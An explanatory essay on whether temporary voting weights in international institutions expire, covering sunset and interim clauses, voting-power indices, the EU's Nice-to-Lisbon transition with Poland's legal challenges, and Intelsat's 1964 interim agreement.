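# Do temporary voting weights in international institutions expire?

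## How votes are weighted and how a weighting can be made temporary

International organisations are bodies that states set up by treaty, and most take at least some decisions by vote. Many give each member one vote. Others use weighted voting, in which a member's number of votes depends on the money it pays in, its population, its use of a shared system or the size of its economy. In *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough survey by the research group Forethought, about 20 per cent of post-war organisations use weighted voting, 45 per cent decide by majority with equal votes and 35 per cent need unanimity.

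Voting weights that suit an organisation's founding members can look wrong twenty years later. Founders often know this, and some have agreed to give certain states extra votes at first and the others a larger share later. The European Union and the satellite consortium Intelsat both made such arrangements, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank have repeatedly promised to review their members' shares. A state that accepts fewer votes now in return for more later has to judge how likely the promise is to be kept, and the best guide is whether similar promises were kept in the past.

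Time limits seem to make agreement easier. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that, in a random sample of treaties, states took twice as long to negotiate agreements without a time limit as those with one. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, treats a time limit as a kind of insurance, because states cannot foresee how an agreement will work out for them and sign more readily when the terms will lapse. Over 80 per cent of the economic agreements that Koremenos (2020) sampled for *The Continent of International Law* have an end date.

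One of these agreements, the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, gave each exporting country a share of total exports, and the same shares determined the exporters' voting weights. As Koremenos recounts in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted room for their shares to grow. Both sides signed because the agreement had a limited term and would be renegotiated at the end of it. The members changed the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and over that time Brazil's share of the export quota fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent.

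The coffee case supports temporary weights, but the whole coffee agreement expired each time, so Brazil could keep a favourable share only by negotiating a new agreement that other exporters would also accept. In a permanent organisation where only the weights are temporary, the members who like them may have no need to negotiate at all.

### Thresholds and the power to block

Each member of the IMF, which lends to governments in financial difficulty, has a quota, an assigned share that determines how much it pays in and most of its votes. (Writers on voting theory also use "quota" for the number of votes a decision needs.) Every member also gets an equal number of basic votes, which matter most to the smallest states. At the World Bank, basic votes always make up 5.55 per cent of the total, according to the Bank's *Allocation of Votes by Organization*. Because the Bank fixes the percentage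 and not the number, basic votes keep the same weight when it issues more shares.

If an organisation raises every member's quota by half, each member has more votes but the same share of the total. Only a realignment, a change in members' relative shares, shifts voting power from one state to another.

The IMF decides ordinary business by a majority of the votes cast. More important matters need a special majority, a threshold well above half of the votes. A change in quotas, for example, needs 85 per cent. A special majority also creates a blocking minority, the smallest group of votes that can stop a decision. Where the threshold is high, a single member may hold enough votes to block one.

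In a hypothetical organisation with four members, A holds 40 votes, B 30, C 16 and D 14, and any change to the weights needs 85 of the 100 votes. The other members hold 60 votes without A, 70 without B and 84 without C, so A, B and C can each block a cut in their own share indefinitely. D cannot, because the others hold 86 votes without it.

### Four ways to promise a change

The value of a promise of new weights depends heavily on the default, the rule that applies if the members decide nothing. Under international law, a treaty without an end date generally stays in force until the parties change or end it. Suppose the founders of the four-member body want ten of B's votes to pass to D after ten years, leaving 40, 20, 16 and 24. They could write this in four ways.

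The most direct way to make a weighting temporary is a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a stated date without any further decision. In the example, D would have 24 votes after ten years even if nobody acted. *Sunset Clauses in International Law and their Consequences for EU Law* (Kouroutakis 2022), a study for the European Parliament, treats this automatic lapse as the defining feature of a true sunset clause and distinguishes it from two other clauses that lawyers easily confuse with it. A duration clause only guarantees that a treaty will last for a minimum period. The Montreux Convention of 1936, on passage through the Turkish straits, has a term of twenty years, but it did not lapse when the term ended. A survival clause keeps some obligations in force after a state has left a treaty, and investment lawyers often call that a sunset clause too.

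A sunset clause can apply to a whole treaty or to a single provision. A clause on voting weights has to apply only to the provision that sets them, because the founders want the organisation to outlast the weights. The founders must therefore agree at the start on the weights that will follow, or the organisation will have no voting rule when the first weights expire.

Even then D is not quite safe, because the members can vote to postpone the date before the ten years are up. If postponement counts as a change to the weights, it needs 85 votes, and A, B and C together have 86. D can guard against this by insisting from the beginning on a rule that nobody can extend the old weights without its consent. Otherwise, it has to hope that A or C will refuse to help B.

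An interim arrangement is weaker because the members call the rule temporary but keep it in force until they agree on a successor. If nobody acts, B keeps its 30 votes. Kouroutakis notes that it is less certain when a rule will end if the ending depends on a future agreement. In the four-member body, a successor needs 85 votes, so B can block it, and B has no reason to hurry unless it wants something that only a final settlement will bring. An outer date removes this problem. SALT II, the American-Soviet arms treaty of 1979, which the United States never ratified, was to remain in force through 31 December 1985 "unless replaced earlier" by a further agreement. Neither side could have prolonged the treaty simply by refusing to negotiate a successor.

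A review clause requires a body to reconsider a rule at set times, but not to change it. The IMF's founding articles, which the Government of Canada's *Bretton Woods and Related Agreements Act* (1985) reproduces in full, include such a clause. The governors must review all quotas at least every five years, and they propose an adjustment only if they think one appropriate. In the four-member body, the ministers would meet in year ten and B would vote no. That would satisfy the review clause, and D would still have 14 votes.

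When an amendment is awaiting ratification, the members have already agreed on the new weights, but too few governments have formally accepted them, which often takes a vote in parliament. The entry-into-force threshold is the number and kind of ratifications that an agreed change needs before it binds anyone. For an amendment to its articles, the IMF needs three fifths of the members, together holding 85 per cent of the votes. The old weights apply until the threshold is met, so B can vote for the change at the meeting, take the credit, and never ratify it.

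Amendments can take many years to enter into force. The Common Fund for Commodities, a small body that finances projects in countries dependent on raw materials, adopted a set of amendments on 10 December 2014 and planned for them to take effect thirteen months later. They entered into force on 10 January 2026, exactly ten years late, according to the official notice in the United Nations' *Agreement Establishing the Common Fund for Commodities* (2026). One of them changed the amendment procedure itself, which required acceptance by all members. Because the governing council had put all the amendments into a single decision, that requirement applied to the whole package. Much of the package concerned the Fund's objectives and functions, so the case is evidence about delay rather than about votes.

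### Votes and influence

A larger share of the votes is not quite the same as more power, though the example has so far treated it that way. Suppose the four members take ordinary decisions by simple majority, so that 51 votes carry a proposal. Theorists call any group with enough votes a winning coalition, and here there are eight: AB, AC, AD, ABC, ABD, ACD, BCD and ABCD.

A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. A is critical in six of the eight: every one that includes it except the coalition of all four, where B, C and D have 60 votes and can manage on their own. B is critical in only two, the pair with A and the trio with C and D. The same goes for C, and for D. The Banzhaf index, the most common measure of voting power in this literature, turns the counts into shares:

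$$\beta_i = \frac{\eta_i}{\sum_j \eta_j}$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the number of coalitions in which member $i$ is critical. The counts are 6, 2, 2 and 2, for a total of 12, so A has half the influence and each of the others has a sixth. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for decisions that need 85 votes, where the only two winning coalitions are the one with A, B and C and the one with all four members.

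| Member | Votes | Critical in (simple majority) | Influence (simple majority) | Influence (85 votes needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 6 coalitions | 50% | 33.3% |
| B | 30 | 2 coalitions | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| C | 16 | 2 coalitions | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| D | 14 | 2 coalitions | 16.7% | 0% |

B has more than twice D's votes but no more influence over ordinary decisions. When the promised ten votes move from B to D after ten years, A, B, C and D have 40, 20, 16 and 24 votes. The same eight coalitions still reach 51, so nobody's influence over ordinary decisions changes. The transfer matters only for the special majority needed to change the weights. A, B and C now have 76 votes without D, which is too few, so D can block a change as every other member can, and its influence over such changes rises from zero to a quarter.

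Luxembourg had one vote in the Council of the European Communities from 1958 to 1972 but, as Petróczy (2025) recalls in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, no influence on any outcome. A decision needed 12 votes, and the other five members held 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2. Because these numbers are all even, no group of those members could be exactly one vote short, so Luxembourg's vote could never be decisive. A country can also gain influence while losing votes. Petróczy cites a 1980 study of a proposed change to the IMF's rules under which 38 countries would have lost voting weight but gained power on the Banzhaf measure.

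Thresholds matter as much as weights. Kurz (2016), in *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF*, calculated exact power indices for all 188 members at the time and found them rather sensitive to the number of votes a decision requires. For the present membership, Petróczy finds that votes and influence match most closely at a threshold of 58 or 59 per cent. A very high threshold has drawbacks even for the largest member. In the example, it reduces the number of coalitions in which A is critical from six to two. Leech, in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, likewise argues that the 85 per cent rule helps the United States block decisions but limits its power to have its own policies accepted.

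These figures need some caution because the Banzhaf index treats every possible coalition as equally likely, which ignores alliances, and because many organisations settle most questions by consensus. The results also depend on the choice of index. Petróczy considers a body in which one member has 20 per cent of the votes and 300 small members split the rest equally. The Banzhaf index gives the large member 99.89 per cent of the influence, while the main alternative, the Shapley–Shubik index, gives it 24.92 per cent. Vote shares are therefore the safer first measure of whether power has shifted, and influence can serve as a check on whether the shift made any difference.

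### Did the rule end on time, and did power move?

Those two questions are the tests for any promise of this kind. A rule ended on time if it stopped applying by the date the members set when they adopted it or, for an interim arrangement with no date, within the time they expected it to last. Power moved if the states waiting for a larger share of the votes received roughly the share they were promised. An equal increase for all members does not count, however large, and neither does a realignment that the members have adopted but not yet brought into force.

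A temporary weighting can expire on schedule and still leave a member with nearly as many votes. For example, B might let its 30 votes lapse on the appointed day after negotiating a successor rule that gives it 29.

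## The European Union's move from Nice votes to the double majority

The European Union first tried a scheduled change of voting rule in the 1960s, when it was still the six-member European Economic Community (EEC). Ministers from the six governments voted in the Council on proposals from the Commission, the Community's executive. The founding treaty gave them twelve years from 1958 to build a common market, in three stages of four years. When the last stage began on 1 January 1966, the Council was to stop requiring unanimity on matters such as grain prices, trade agreements and movements of capital, and decide them by qualified majority, which then meant 12 of 17 votes.

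The change required no further agreement. As van Middelaar explains in *Spanning the River* (2008), the six governments had needed a controversial decision to enter the second stage in 1962, but the third would start automatically. France therefore could not vote against it. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, did not accept that a foreign majority could overrule an unwilling nation. According to *The Luxembourg Compromise* (2013), a short history from the Luxembourg research centre CVCE, he also opposed a plan to give the European Parliament and the Commission more power over the budget.

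France broke openly with its partners over farm subsidies. The temporary arrangement that paid for them expired at the end of June 1965. The Commission had tied its replacement to the budget plan, and the ministers did not reach agreement in time. De Gaulle recalled his representatives on 6 July, and France boycotted the Council for the rest of the year. He privately called the farm dispute an "unexpected pretext". In van Middelaar's account, the unspoken aim was to stop majority voting. In October the French foreign minister asked for a "comprehensive revision" of the treaty.

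The treaty's provisions on majority voting took effect on schedule and as written, while the French chair was still empty. On 29 January 1966 the six governments reached a settlement in Luxembourg. If a decision affected one country's very important interests, the ministers would try for a reasonable time to find a solution acceptable to all, even where the treaty allowed a majority vote. The French delegation added that in such cases the talks had to continue until everyone agreed, but the other five governments did not accept this.

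The British minister Roy Hattersley described this Luxembourg compromise in parliament as "a practical understanding" that left every treaty article formally unchanged (Hansard, 1974). But it had a large effect on voting. According to *Not Dead Yet* (2017), an article in the *European Constitutional Law Review*, the French position would have given each government a veto in some cases, but the practice that developed after 1966 went much further and led the Council to decide by consensus.

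The unanimity rule ended on schedule, but this did not shift power. Van Middelaar objects to the common view that the settlement began a blockade. France returned to its seat without having changed the treaty, and he thinks the Community came out stronger. His view is fair as far as the treaty text goes, since later governments could still use the majority rule. But a government that had signed the treaty expecting majority votes from 1966 got few of them.

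### The Nice weights and the Lisbon rule

The EU's member states used the Treaty of Lisbon to schedule another change. They signed the treaty in December 2007, and it entered into force on 1 December 2009. This time the old rule was a set of voting weights from the earlier Treaty of Nice.

Under the Nice rule, each state had a fixed number of votes. More populous states had more, but far fewer than in proportion to their population. The EU General Court's *Poland v Commission* (2021) gives the full list. Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom had 29 votes each, Spain and Poland 27 each, Romania 14, the Netherlands 13, and Malta the fewest, with 3. With 28 member states, the total was 352. A proposal from the Commission passed if it had at least 260 votes from a majority of the states. Any government could also ask for a check that the states in favour had at least 62 per cent of the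 EU's population. Leaving that check aside, it took 93 votes to block a proposal.

The Lisbon rule replaced the table of votes with a "double majority". A proposal passes if at least 55 per cent of the states, and no fewer than fifteen, vote for it and those states contain at least 65 per cent of the population. In a union of 28, this meant that a proposal needed 16 states, so 13 could block it. A smaller group could also block it if it had at least four members and more than 35 per cent of the population. Without the four-member condition, Germany, France and the United Kingdom, with about 41 per cent of the population between them, could have blocked any proposal on their own, as they could under the Nice rule by asking for the population check.

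The Nice system gave Poland only two votes fewer than Germany, which has more than twice as many people. According to Agence Europe's *End of transitional voting system raises questions over imperfections in Lisbon Treaty* (2017), a report from a Brussels news service, the move to the double majority raised the relative weight of the four largest states: Germany from 8 to 16 per cent, France from 8 to 13, the United Kingdom from 8 to 12 or 13, and Italy from 8 to 12. Poland stayed at between 7 and 8 per cent.

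A country can lose blocking power even if its voting share stays the same, when other countries' shares double. Under Nice, Poland had 27 of the 93 votes needed for a blocking minority, or 29 per cent, and Germany had 31 per cent. Under Lisbon, Poland supplies about 7.5 of the 35 percentage points of population needed, or 21 per cent, and Germany supplies 46 per cent. Poland therefore had to find more partners to block a decision than before, while Germany needed fewer.

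### What Poland got in return

Lech Kaczyński, Poland's president, and his twin brother Jarosław, its prime minister, opposed the double majority more stubbornly than any other leaders. The heads of government settled the dispute at a Brussels summit in June 2007, and the terms went into Protocol 36, an annex to the treaties. The Nice weights would stay in force until 31 October 2014, almost five years after the rest of the Lisbon Treaty took effect. The double majority would become the default on 1 November 2014, but until 31 March 2017 any government could ask the Council to adopt a particular act under the Nice rule.

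Requesting a vote under the old rules was meant to be easy. Council of the EU's *Council Decision of 29 September 2014* (2014) let a government write to the Council's secretary-general or make the request at a meeting of ministers or ambassadors, where the minutes had to record it. The other governments could not refuse. Emiliou (2022), an advocate general advising the EU's highest court, describes the request in the opinion *Commission v Poland* as a right that left the Council no discretion, because the protocol says that in such a case the old rules "shall apply".

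This is a true sunset clause on the weights alone, with the successor rule already written into the treaty. It also had the protection that D wanted in the four-member example, because postponing either date would have required a treaty amendment ratified by every member state. Poland could have asked for more time in 2014 or in 2017, but Germany and France would have had to agree, and they had good reason to refuse. The larger states' concession was to wait seven years after signing in 2007 for the default to change.

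### The emissions-trading vote of February 2017

According to Agence Europe, the Council never used the Nice rule in the 29 months when governments could ask for it. Several governments tried to have it applied, but none succeeded. The latest attempt concerned the emissions trading system (ETS), the market in which European power stations and factories buy and sell permits to emit carbon dioxide.

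On 28 February 2017 the environment ministers met to agree a position on reforming the EU's emissions trading system for 2021 to 2030. Malta, which chaired the meeting, needed four attempts and a late Czech proposal on cancelling surplus permits before declaring a deal. Agence Europe's *Council reaches political agreement on more effective ETS post-2020* names nine governments that did not support the text: Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland, Croatia and Cyprus. The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2017) give the same number without the names. Poland protested at once that the chair had ignored a blocking minority. A representative from the Council's legal department answered that 19 states with 71.4 per cent of the population were in favour.

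Both counts were correct. In the Nice table, Italy has 29 votes, Poland 27, Romania 14, Hungary 12, Bulgaria 10, Lithuania and Croatia 7 each, and Latvia and Cyprus 4 each, for a total of 114.

| Rule and test | The nine opponents had | Needed to block | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice, weighted votes | 114 of 352 | 93 | Yes |
| Nice, number of states | 9 of 28 | 14 | No |
| Nice, population (on request) | 28.6% | more than 38% | No |
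| Lisbon, number of states | 9 of 28 | 13 | No |
| Lisbon, population | 28.6% | more than 35% | No |

Failing any one test defeats a proposal, so the reform would have failed under the Nice rule, with only 238 of the 260 votes it needed. Under the Lisbon rule, the opponents were far short of being able to block it.

The count assumes that the nine would have stayed together in a formal vote, which is uncertain, and the Maltese minister in the chair said that no vote had taken place. Croatia told the meeting that it supported the aims of the reform in principle but objected to how the law calculated its share of the permits, so a concession might have won it over. Losing Croatia alone would not have broken the group, which had 21 votes to spare. Only Italy or Poland could have broken it by leaving alone. Italy's position is the less certain of the two, because part of its complaint was that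 the chair had rushed through a last-minute text.

Poland's minister asked for a vote under the Nice rule and pointed out that the transitional period had a month left. The Council's lawyers disagreed, arguing that the right to request such a vote applied only when the Council voted to adopt a law, and that the ministers were only settling an informal position that day for their talks with the European Parliament.

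That reading has some support in the protocol, which gives governments the right "when an act is to be adopted", but it left the right with very little use. One diplomat told Agence Europe that the vast majority of draft laws now pass at first reading, where the Council agrees its position before informal talks with the Parliament begin. The ministers do vote on the final text, but by then they have reached a deal with the Parliament and would have to undo it. Before the Lisbon Treaty, important laws always went to a second reading. The diplomat wondered whether to rethink the procedure, which seemed designed never to apply in full.

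Talks with the Parliament on the emissions reform had not yet started, and the final vote was bound to come after 31 March. The nine governments were angry enough to consider taking the matter to the leaders' summit in March. In *Summit could see challenge to Council post-2020 ETS agreement in principle*, Niang and Petitjean quote a European source who called it "a political mistake" to push a text through against nine states, and mention several delegations that did not want the summit to become an appeals body.

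The absence of any Nice vote therefore does not show that nobody wanted one. Some of the requests might have changed nothing, but the emissions request came from a group with enough votes to win, and the lawyers stopped it on procedural grounds.

### A vote under the old rule, four years late

On 30 March 2017, one day before the right expired, Poland again requested a vote under the Nice rule, and the dispute went to court. The Commission had sent a draft decision on pollution limits for large power plants to a committee of national officials that votes by the same majority rules as the Council. On 23 March it had invited the members to vote on 28 April. The Commission refused Poland's request on 10 April because the vote would take place after 31 March.

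The committee approved the draft under the double majority. Twenty states voted for it, and they contained 65.14 per cent of the EU's population, about 700,000 people more than the required 65 per cent. Hungary later argued in court that the draft could not have reached the threshold under the Nice rule. This is plausible given how close the population count was, but the judgment does not list the eight states that voted against.

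Poland sued, and the parties disagreed about what had to happen by 31 March 2017. Poland said that only the request had to be made by then, while the Commission said that the vote had to take place by then too. Otherwise, the Commission argued, a single government could prolong the transition indefinitely, and nobody would know in advance when the old rule would end.

The General Court found the wording of the protocol unclear in every language version and decided the case on its purpose. It reasoned that if governments could make a request until the last day of the period, a request made that day had to be able to have an effect. Under the Commission's reading, a request made in the final weeks would have come too late to have any effect, and the chair of a meeting could have defeated any request by scheduling the vote for April. Poland's request could never have succeeded under that reading,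 because the date of the vote had been set a week earlier. In January 2021 the court annulled the decision on power plants.

Emiliou, advising on the Commission's appeal, came to the same view. He also addressed the fear of an endless transition: a valid request could concern only a draft that had been duly presented for adoption by 31 March 2017, so such cases were few and their number could not grow. The Commission also argued that the Lisbon rule was more democratic. Emiliou thought this irrelevant because the same governments had agreed on both the transition and the new rule. In *Wyrok Trybunału* (2022), the Polish text of its judgment of 14 July, the Court of Justice of the EU dismissed the appeal.

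It is hard to say whether this would have helped Poland on emissions trading. The lawyers had refused that request because of the kind of vote, and the judges ruled only on its timing. Under the court's reading, a request for the final vote on the emissions law, submitted before the end of March 2017, might have counted, unless the text was not yet a draft duly presented for adoption.

Meanwhile, the Commission had to replace the decision on power plants, and the General Court had ordered it to do so under the Nice rule. In a Commission letter to the committee, *Judgement in Case T-699/17 Poland v. European Commission*, Willems (2021) gave the deadline as 27 January 2022. The United Kingdom, which had held 29 votes, had already left, but the treaty's table still described a union of 28. A literal reading would have kept the threshold at 260 votes, raising it from 74 to 80 per cent of the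 total. Emiliou accepted that Brexit might cause complications of this kind, but did not think they justified reading the protocol differently.

Poland won its case, but the replacement decision of 30 November 2021 readopted the same pollution limits for Polish power plants. The court had also ordered the old limits to stay in force in the meantime. The new decision's preamble, in Genorma's copy of *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/2326 of 30 November 2021*, states that the committee's opinion had to follow the Nice rule and was favourable. Niang, in *Emissions from large combustion plants*, likewise reports that the member states supported the text.

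The Nice weights ended on time, with one small exception. No government could request them after 31 March 2017, but a request made the day before that deadline led to their use in a committee vote more than four years later. Power also shifted as promised. In the Council, it shifted in November 2014, because ministers never voted under the old rule after that.

### The Ioannina compromise

In 2007 Poland also demanded a stronger version of a device agreed in 1994. Austria, Finland and Sweden were due to join the EU in 1995, and the number of votes needed to block a proposal was set to rise from 23 to 26. John Major's British government wanted to keep it at 23. In March 1994, foreign ministers meeting in Ioannina, Greece, agreed that if a proposal's opponents had 23 to 25 votes, the Council would keep seeking a compromise for a reasonable period.

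This was a duty to keep talking with a minority too small to block a decision, and European Voice (1995) describes it as a way to give the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, an honourable retreat. Ministers first invoked it at a meeting on agriculture in October 1995. According to the German broadcaster DW, they seldom did so afterwards because the Council normally tries to reach consensus anyway.

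In the Lisbon negotiations, Poland wanted the Council to adopt the clause as a formal, binding decision, and DW reports that it argued for defining a "reasonable time" as two years. In a declaration attached to the treaty, the European Union (2007) promised that the Council would adopt the decision on the day of signature, and the Council did so. But the Council of the EU's *Council Decision of 13 December 2007* (2009), also known as 2009/857/EC, does not include the two-year limit. It still says only "within a reasonable time", and adds that the talks must not breach any deadline in EU law.

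The decision had two stages, timed to match the end of the Nice rule. From 1 November 2014, a group of states could demand further discussion if it had three quarters of the population, or three quarters of the number of states, needed for a blocking minority. On 1 April 2017, the day Poland lost the right to ask for the Nice weights, the threshold fell to 55 per cent. In a union of 28, this lowered the requirement from ten states to eight, or from about 26 per cent of the population to about 19. The clause has no end date, and with today's 27 members the requirement is still eight states.

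The nine opponents of the emissions reform had 28.6 per cent of the population, which would have met even the higher threshold in force in February 2017. Invoking the clause might have faced the same legal objection as the request for a Nice vote, because the clause also refers to the Council adopting an act.

There seems to be no public record of any government invoking the clause since April 2017, although ambassadors may well have mentioned it in their closed meetings. The clearest recent opportunity came on 9 January 2026, when the member states approved a trade agreement with Mercosur, the South American bloc. Notes from Poland (2026) reports that Poland, France, Austria, Hungary and Ireland voted against, and the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, adds that Belgium abstained. France and Poland alone have about 23 per cent of the EU's population, so the five could have insisted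 on more discussion.

The Polish government said instead that it would challenge the agreement in the EU's top court. The European Parliament then voted narrowly to refer the agreement to the same court. The Centre for European Reform estimated that this could delay ratification by up to two years, the same delay Poland had wanted from Ioannina. The clause gives a defeated minority only more talks, and governments that have opposed a deal through decades of negotiation may see little point in them.

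### The Commission kept its size

The Lisbon Treaty also provided for a smaller Commission, starting on the same date as the double majority, but this change never took effect. The Commission has one member from each country. Article 17(5) of the EU Treaty, reproduced in *Evolution of treaty articles concerning the election of the President*, would have reduced it on 1 November 2014 to two thirds of the number of member states. Seats would have rotated on a strictly equal basis, so every country, large or small, would have gone without a commissioner about one term in three.

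The governments had promised something similar before. A protocol to the Treaty of Nice provided that once the EU had 27 member states, the Commission would have fewer members than there were states. The exact number was left to a unanimous decision. The EU reached 27 members when Romania and Bulgaria joined, but negotiations on the next treaty overtook the decision (Böttner 2018, *The Size and Structure of the European Commission*). The draft constitution for Europe, which never entered into force, would have fixed the number at 15.

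Article 17(5) was stronger than the Nice protocol because the Commission would shrink by default, without any further decision. But this default applied "unless the European Council, acting unanimously, decides to alter this number". The European Council, the regular meeting of the heads of state or government, can use this power without any treaty amendment or ratification.

Irish voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty in a referendum in 2008, and the loss of a guaranteed commissioner was among their concerns. In December 2008 and June 2009, EU leaders agreed to keep one commissioner per country if the treaty entered into force. The European Council adopted the decision to do this on 22 May 2013, almost a year and a half before the number of commissioners was due to be cut, and the decision's preamble gives the Irish concerns as the reason. In a statement that day, the European Council (2013)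 said that the decision "in effect maintains the current practice".

The double majority and the smaller Commission were both due to begin automatically on 1 November 2014, but only the double majority did. Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom wanted it because it gave them more votes in the Council, and any one of them could have blocked a treaty amendment to postpone it. A smaller Commission might have worked better for the EU as a whole, but no particular government gained from it. Each stood to lose its own seat for part of the time, and the treaty let them cancel the cut together in a single meeting.

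The European Council also promised to review its 2013 decision well before the appointment of either the Commission that would follow the one taking office in 2014 or the first Commission after a 30th state joined. No 30th state has joined, so the review was due before the new Commission of 2019. Lenaers (2018), a Dutch member of the European Parliament, reminded the Council of this promise in a written question, *Composition of the European Commission*, and asked whether it would need a unanimous decision to keep the Commission's present size or to cut it. No result of any such review seems to have been published. The Commission that took office in December 2024 has 27 members, one from each member state.

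## Intelsat's interim agreement, 1964 to 1973

The European Union's voting rule changed in 2014 because the governments had set both the date and the new rule seven years earlier. The founders of Intelsat, the consortium that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites, set neither an end date nor a successor for their first voting rule. The treaty they signed in August 1964 gave the United States more than half of the votes under "interim arrangements", which would last until the members agreed on a replacement. The United States could probably have kept its majority by rejecting every proposed replacement, but it gave the majority up in February 1973, three years later than the founders had planned.

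### A technical lead and a hurry

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first man into space in April 1961. Two days after that flight, President Kennedy asked aides how the United States could win the space race. They recommended a moon landing and a global satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the network was attractive because the United States was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and because a network that reached developing countries would spread American influence there. The government also wanted to forestall AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States and planned its own system, mainly for rich countries.

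In August 1962 Congress provided for a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation or Comsat, to build the network together with other countries. Half of its shares went to telephone and telegraph companies and half to the public. Comsat hardly needed foreign money or engineers. It ordered the first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1964 and raised about $196 million from shareholders in June (COMSAT 1978). The treaty, signed that August, estimated that the whole system would cost $200 million during the interim period.

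Foreign governments still had something to offer, because a satellite call needs a ground station at both ends. A network imposed by the United States would also have been poor propaganda. European governments considered threatening to build a rival, saw that they lacked the technology, and decided to bargain as a single bloc. The Americans kept the talks small. They avoided the United Nations, where they feared Soviet delay and a demand for one vote per country, and they insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans. The Americans were in a hurry partly because telephone companies planned a large expansion of cable capacity by 1966, which could have made satellites unprofitable.

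The promise of a later renegotiation made a quick deal possible. According to Forethought, all sides expected the American lead to shrink, which would put the Europeans in a stronger position later. The US negotiators expected to have to make promises about what would follow in exchange for control of the interim period, and they tried to make that period as long as they could. They cared most about the early decisions, especially the choice of satellite type.

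Shifflet (1985), in *An Historical Analysis of the Relationship Between Comsat and INTELSAT*, starts from the different premise that the United States meant Comsat to run the system indefinitely and expected to keep its monopoly on the technology. Some officials may well have hoped for this. The treaty allowed for it, since the members had to consider whether to make the interim arrangements permanent.

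### The weights of 1964

Each member had a quota, which set its votes and its share of the costs and ownership of the satellites. The annex to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists nineteen prospective members. The United States had 61.0 per cent, the United Kingdom 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2.0. The Vatican had the smallest quota, 0.05. The negotiators had estimated future use from international telephone traffic and domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. Including the domestic calls raised the American figure because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

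A committee representing the larger members and groups of smaller ones ran the consortium. It had to try for unanimity. If it failed, it decided by a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could outvote everyone else combined on ordinary matters. The United States could not hold a meeting alone, because a quorum required members with at least 8.5 votes in addition to those of the largest member.

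Article V listed fourteen matters that needed wider support, including the type of satellite, the budget, launches, large contracts, the charges for use, the quotas of some new members and Comsat's pay as manager. On these, the members in favour needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had, which in 1964 meant 73.5 votes. The other eighteen members had 39 votes in total, so they could decide none of these matters without the United States, which in turn needed about a third of their votes.

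The extra 12.5 votes protected the Europeans as a group. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 votes together, so even with their support the United States needed at least four votes from Europe, which Britain, France or West Germany could supply alone. But on some matters the margin fell to 8.5 if the committee had not decided within sixty days. These were the choice of satellite for the first global coverage, which the founders hoped to achieve in late 1967, and particular budgets, contracts and launches in the early phases. The United States and its three non-European allies then had exactly enough votes to go ahead, so the negotiators almost certainly chose the figure deliberately.

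New members could join later, and every quota then shrank in proportion to make room for them. Article XII limited the newcomers' original quotas to 17 per cent in total, so the founders would keep at least 83 per cent of the votes. The lowest share to which newcomers could reduce the United States was therefore

$$61.0 \times 0.83 = 50.63$$

The United States would keep a majority however many countries joined. Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1 per cent and the guaranteed minimum as 50.5 per cent. These figures are inconsistent, because the minimum was 83 per cent of the initial share, and 83 per cent of 60.1 is 49.9. The annex to the agreement gives the initial share as 61.0 per cent in both its English and French versions, and the nineteen quotas add up to 100 only with that number.

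New members weakened the Europeans more than they weakened the United States. Once the new members held about 4.4 per cent of the votes, the Americans could in principle collect the extra 12.5 per cent they needed from them and from Canada, Australia and Japan, without any European votes. European governments so had a reason of their own to want a successor agreement soon.

### A duty to meet, but none to agree

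Article IX required the committee to report by 1 January 1969 on "definitive arrangements" to replace the interim ones, and the United States to convene a conference within three months of the report. The governments agreed to seek a successor that would be in force by 1 January 1970. Whatever its form, the successor had to be open to all members of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications. It also had to protect the members' investments and give every party a chance to help decide general policy, but the founders did not promise any particular redistribution of votes.

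Under Article XV, the interim agreement stayed in force until the definitive arrangements replaced it, so the target date had no legal effect. A government that preferred the 1964 voting weights could keep them by continuing to disagree. The only firm obligation was to convene the conference, and it fell on the United States, which had the least reason of any member to hurry.

The talks began on time. The committee reported in December 1968, and delegates met in Washington from 24 February to 21 March 1969. By then Intelsat had 69 members. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985), Washburn, who later led the US delegation, recalled that the organisation had until then been "very much a creature of the United States", and that the central issue was whether and how to internationalise it.

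The Americans at first wanted to change little. *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a US position paper, sets out the government's October 1967 proposals. A governing body of about the same size would replace the committee, an annual assembly would be "of low key importance", and Comsat would remain manager "at least for the present". The INTELSAT Plenipotentiary Conference's *List of Documents* (1969) records other governments' proposals by title. Canada, West Germany and India submitted joint papers on the structure of the organisation and on voting in its governing body. Belgium and France submitted one on international management, and Australia, Belgium and Chile proposed a four-tier structure.

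The conference broke up without an agreement, although Leonard Marks, who led the US delegation, had thought that one conference would be enough. A preparatory committee met three times in 1969 to narrow the options, and the target date of 1 January 1970 passed with the interim rules still in force. At a second conference, in February and March 1970, Japan and Australia offered a package of compromises, which a working group turned into a draft treaty over the rest of the year. Delegates settled the last disputes in May 1971, after 27 months of negotiation.

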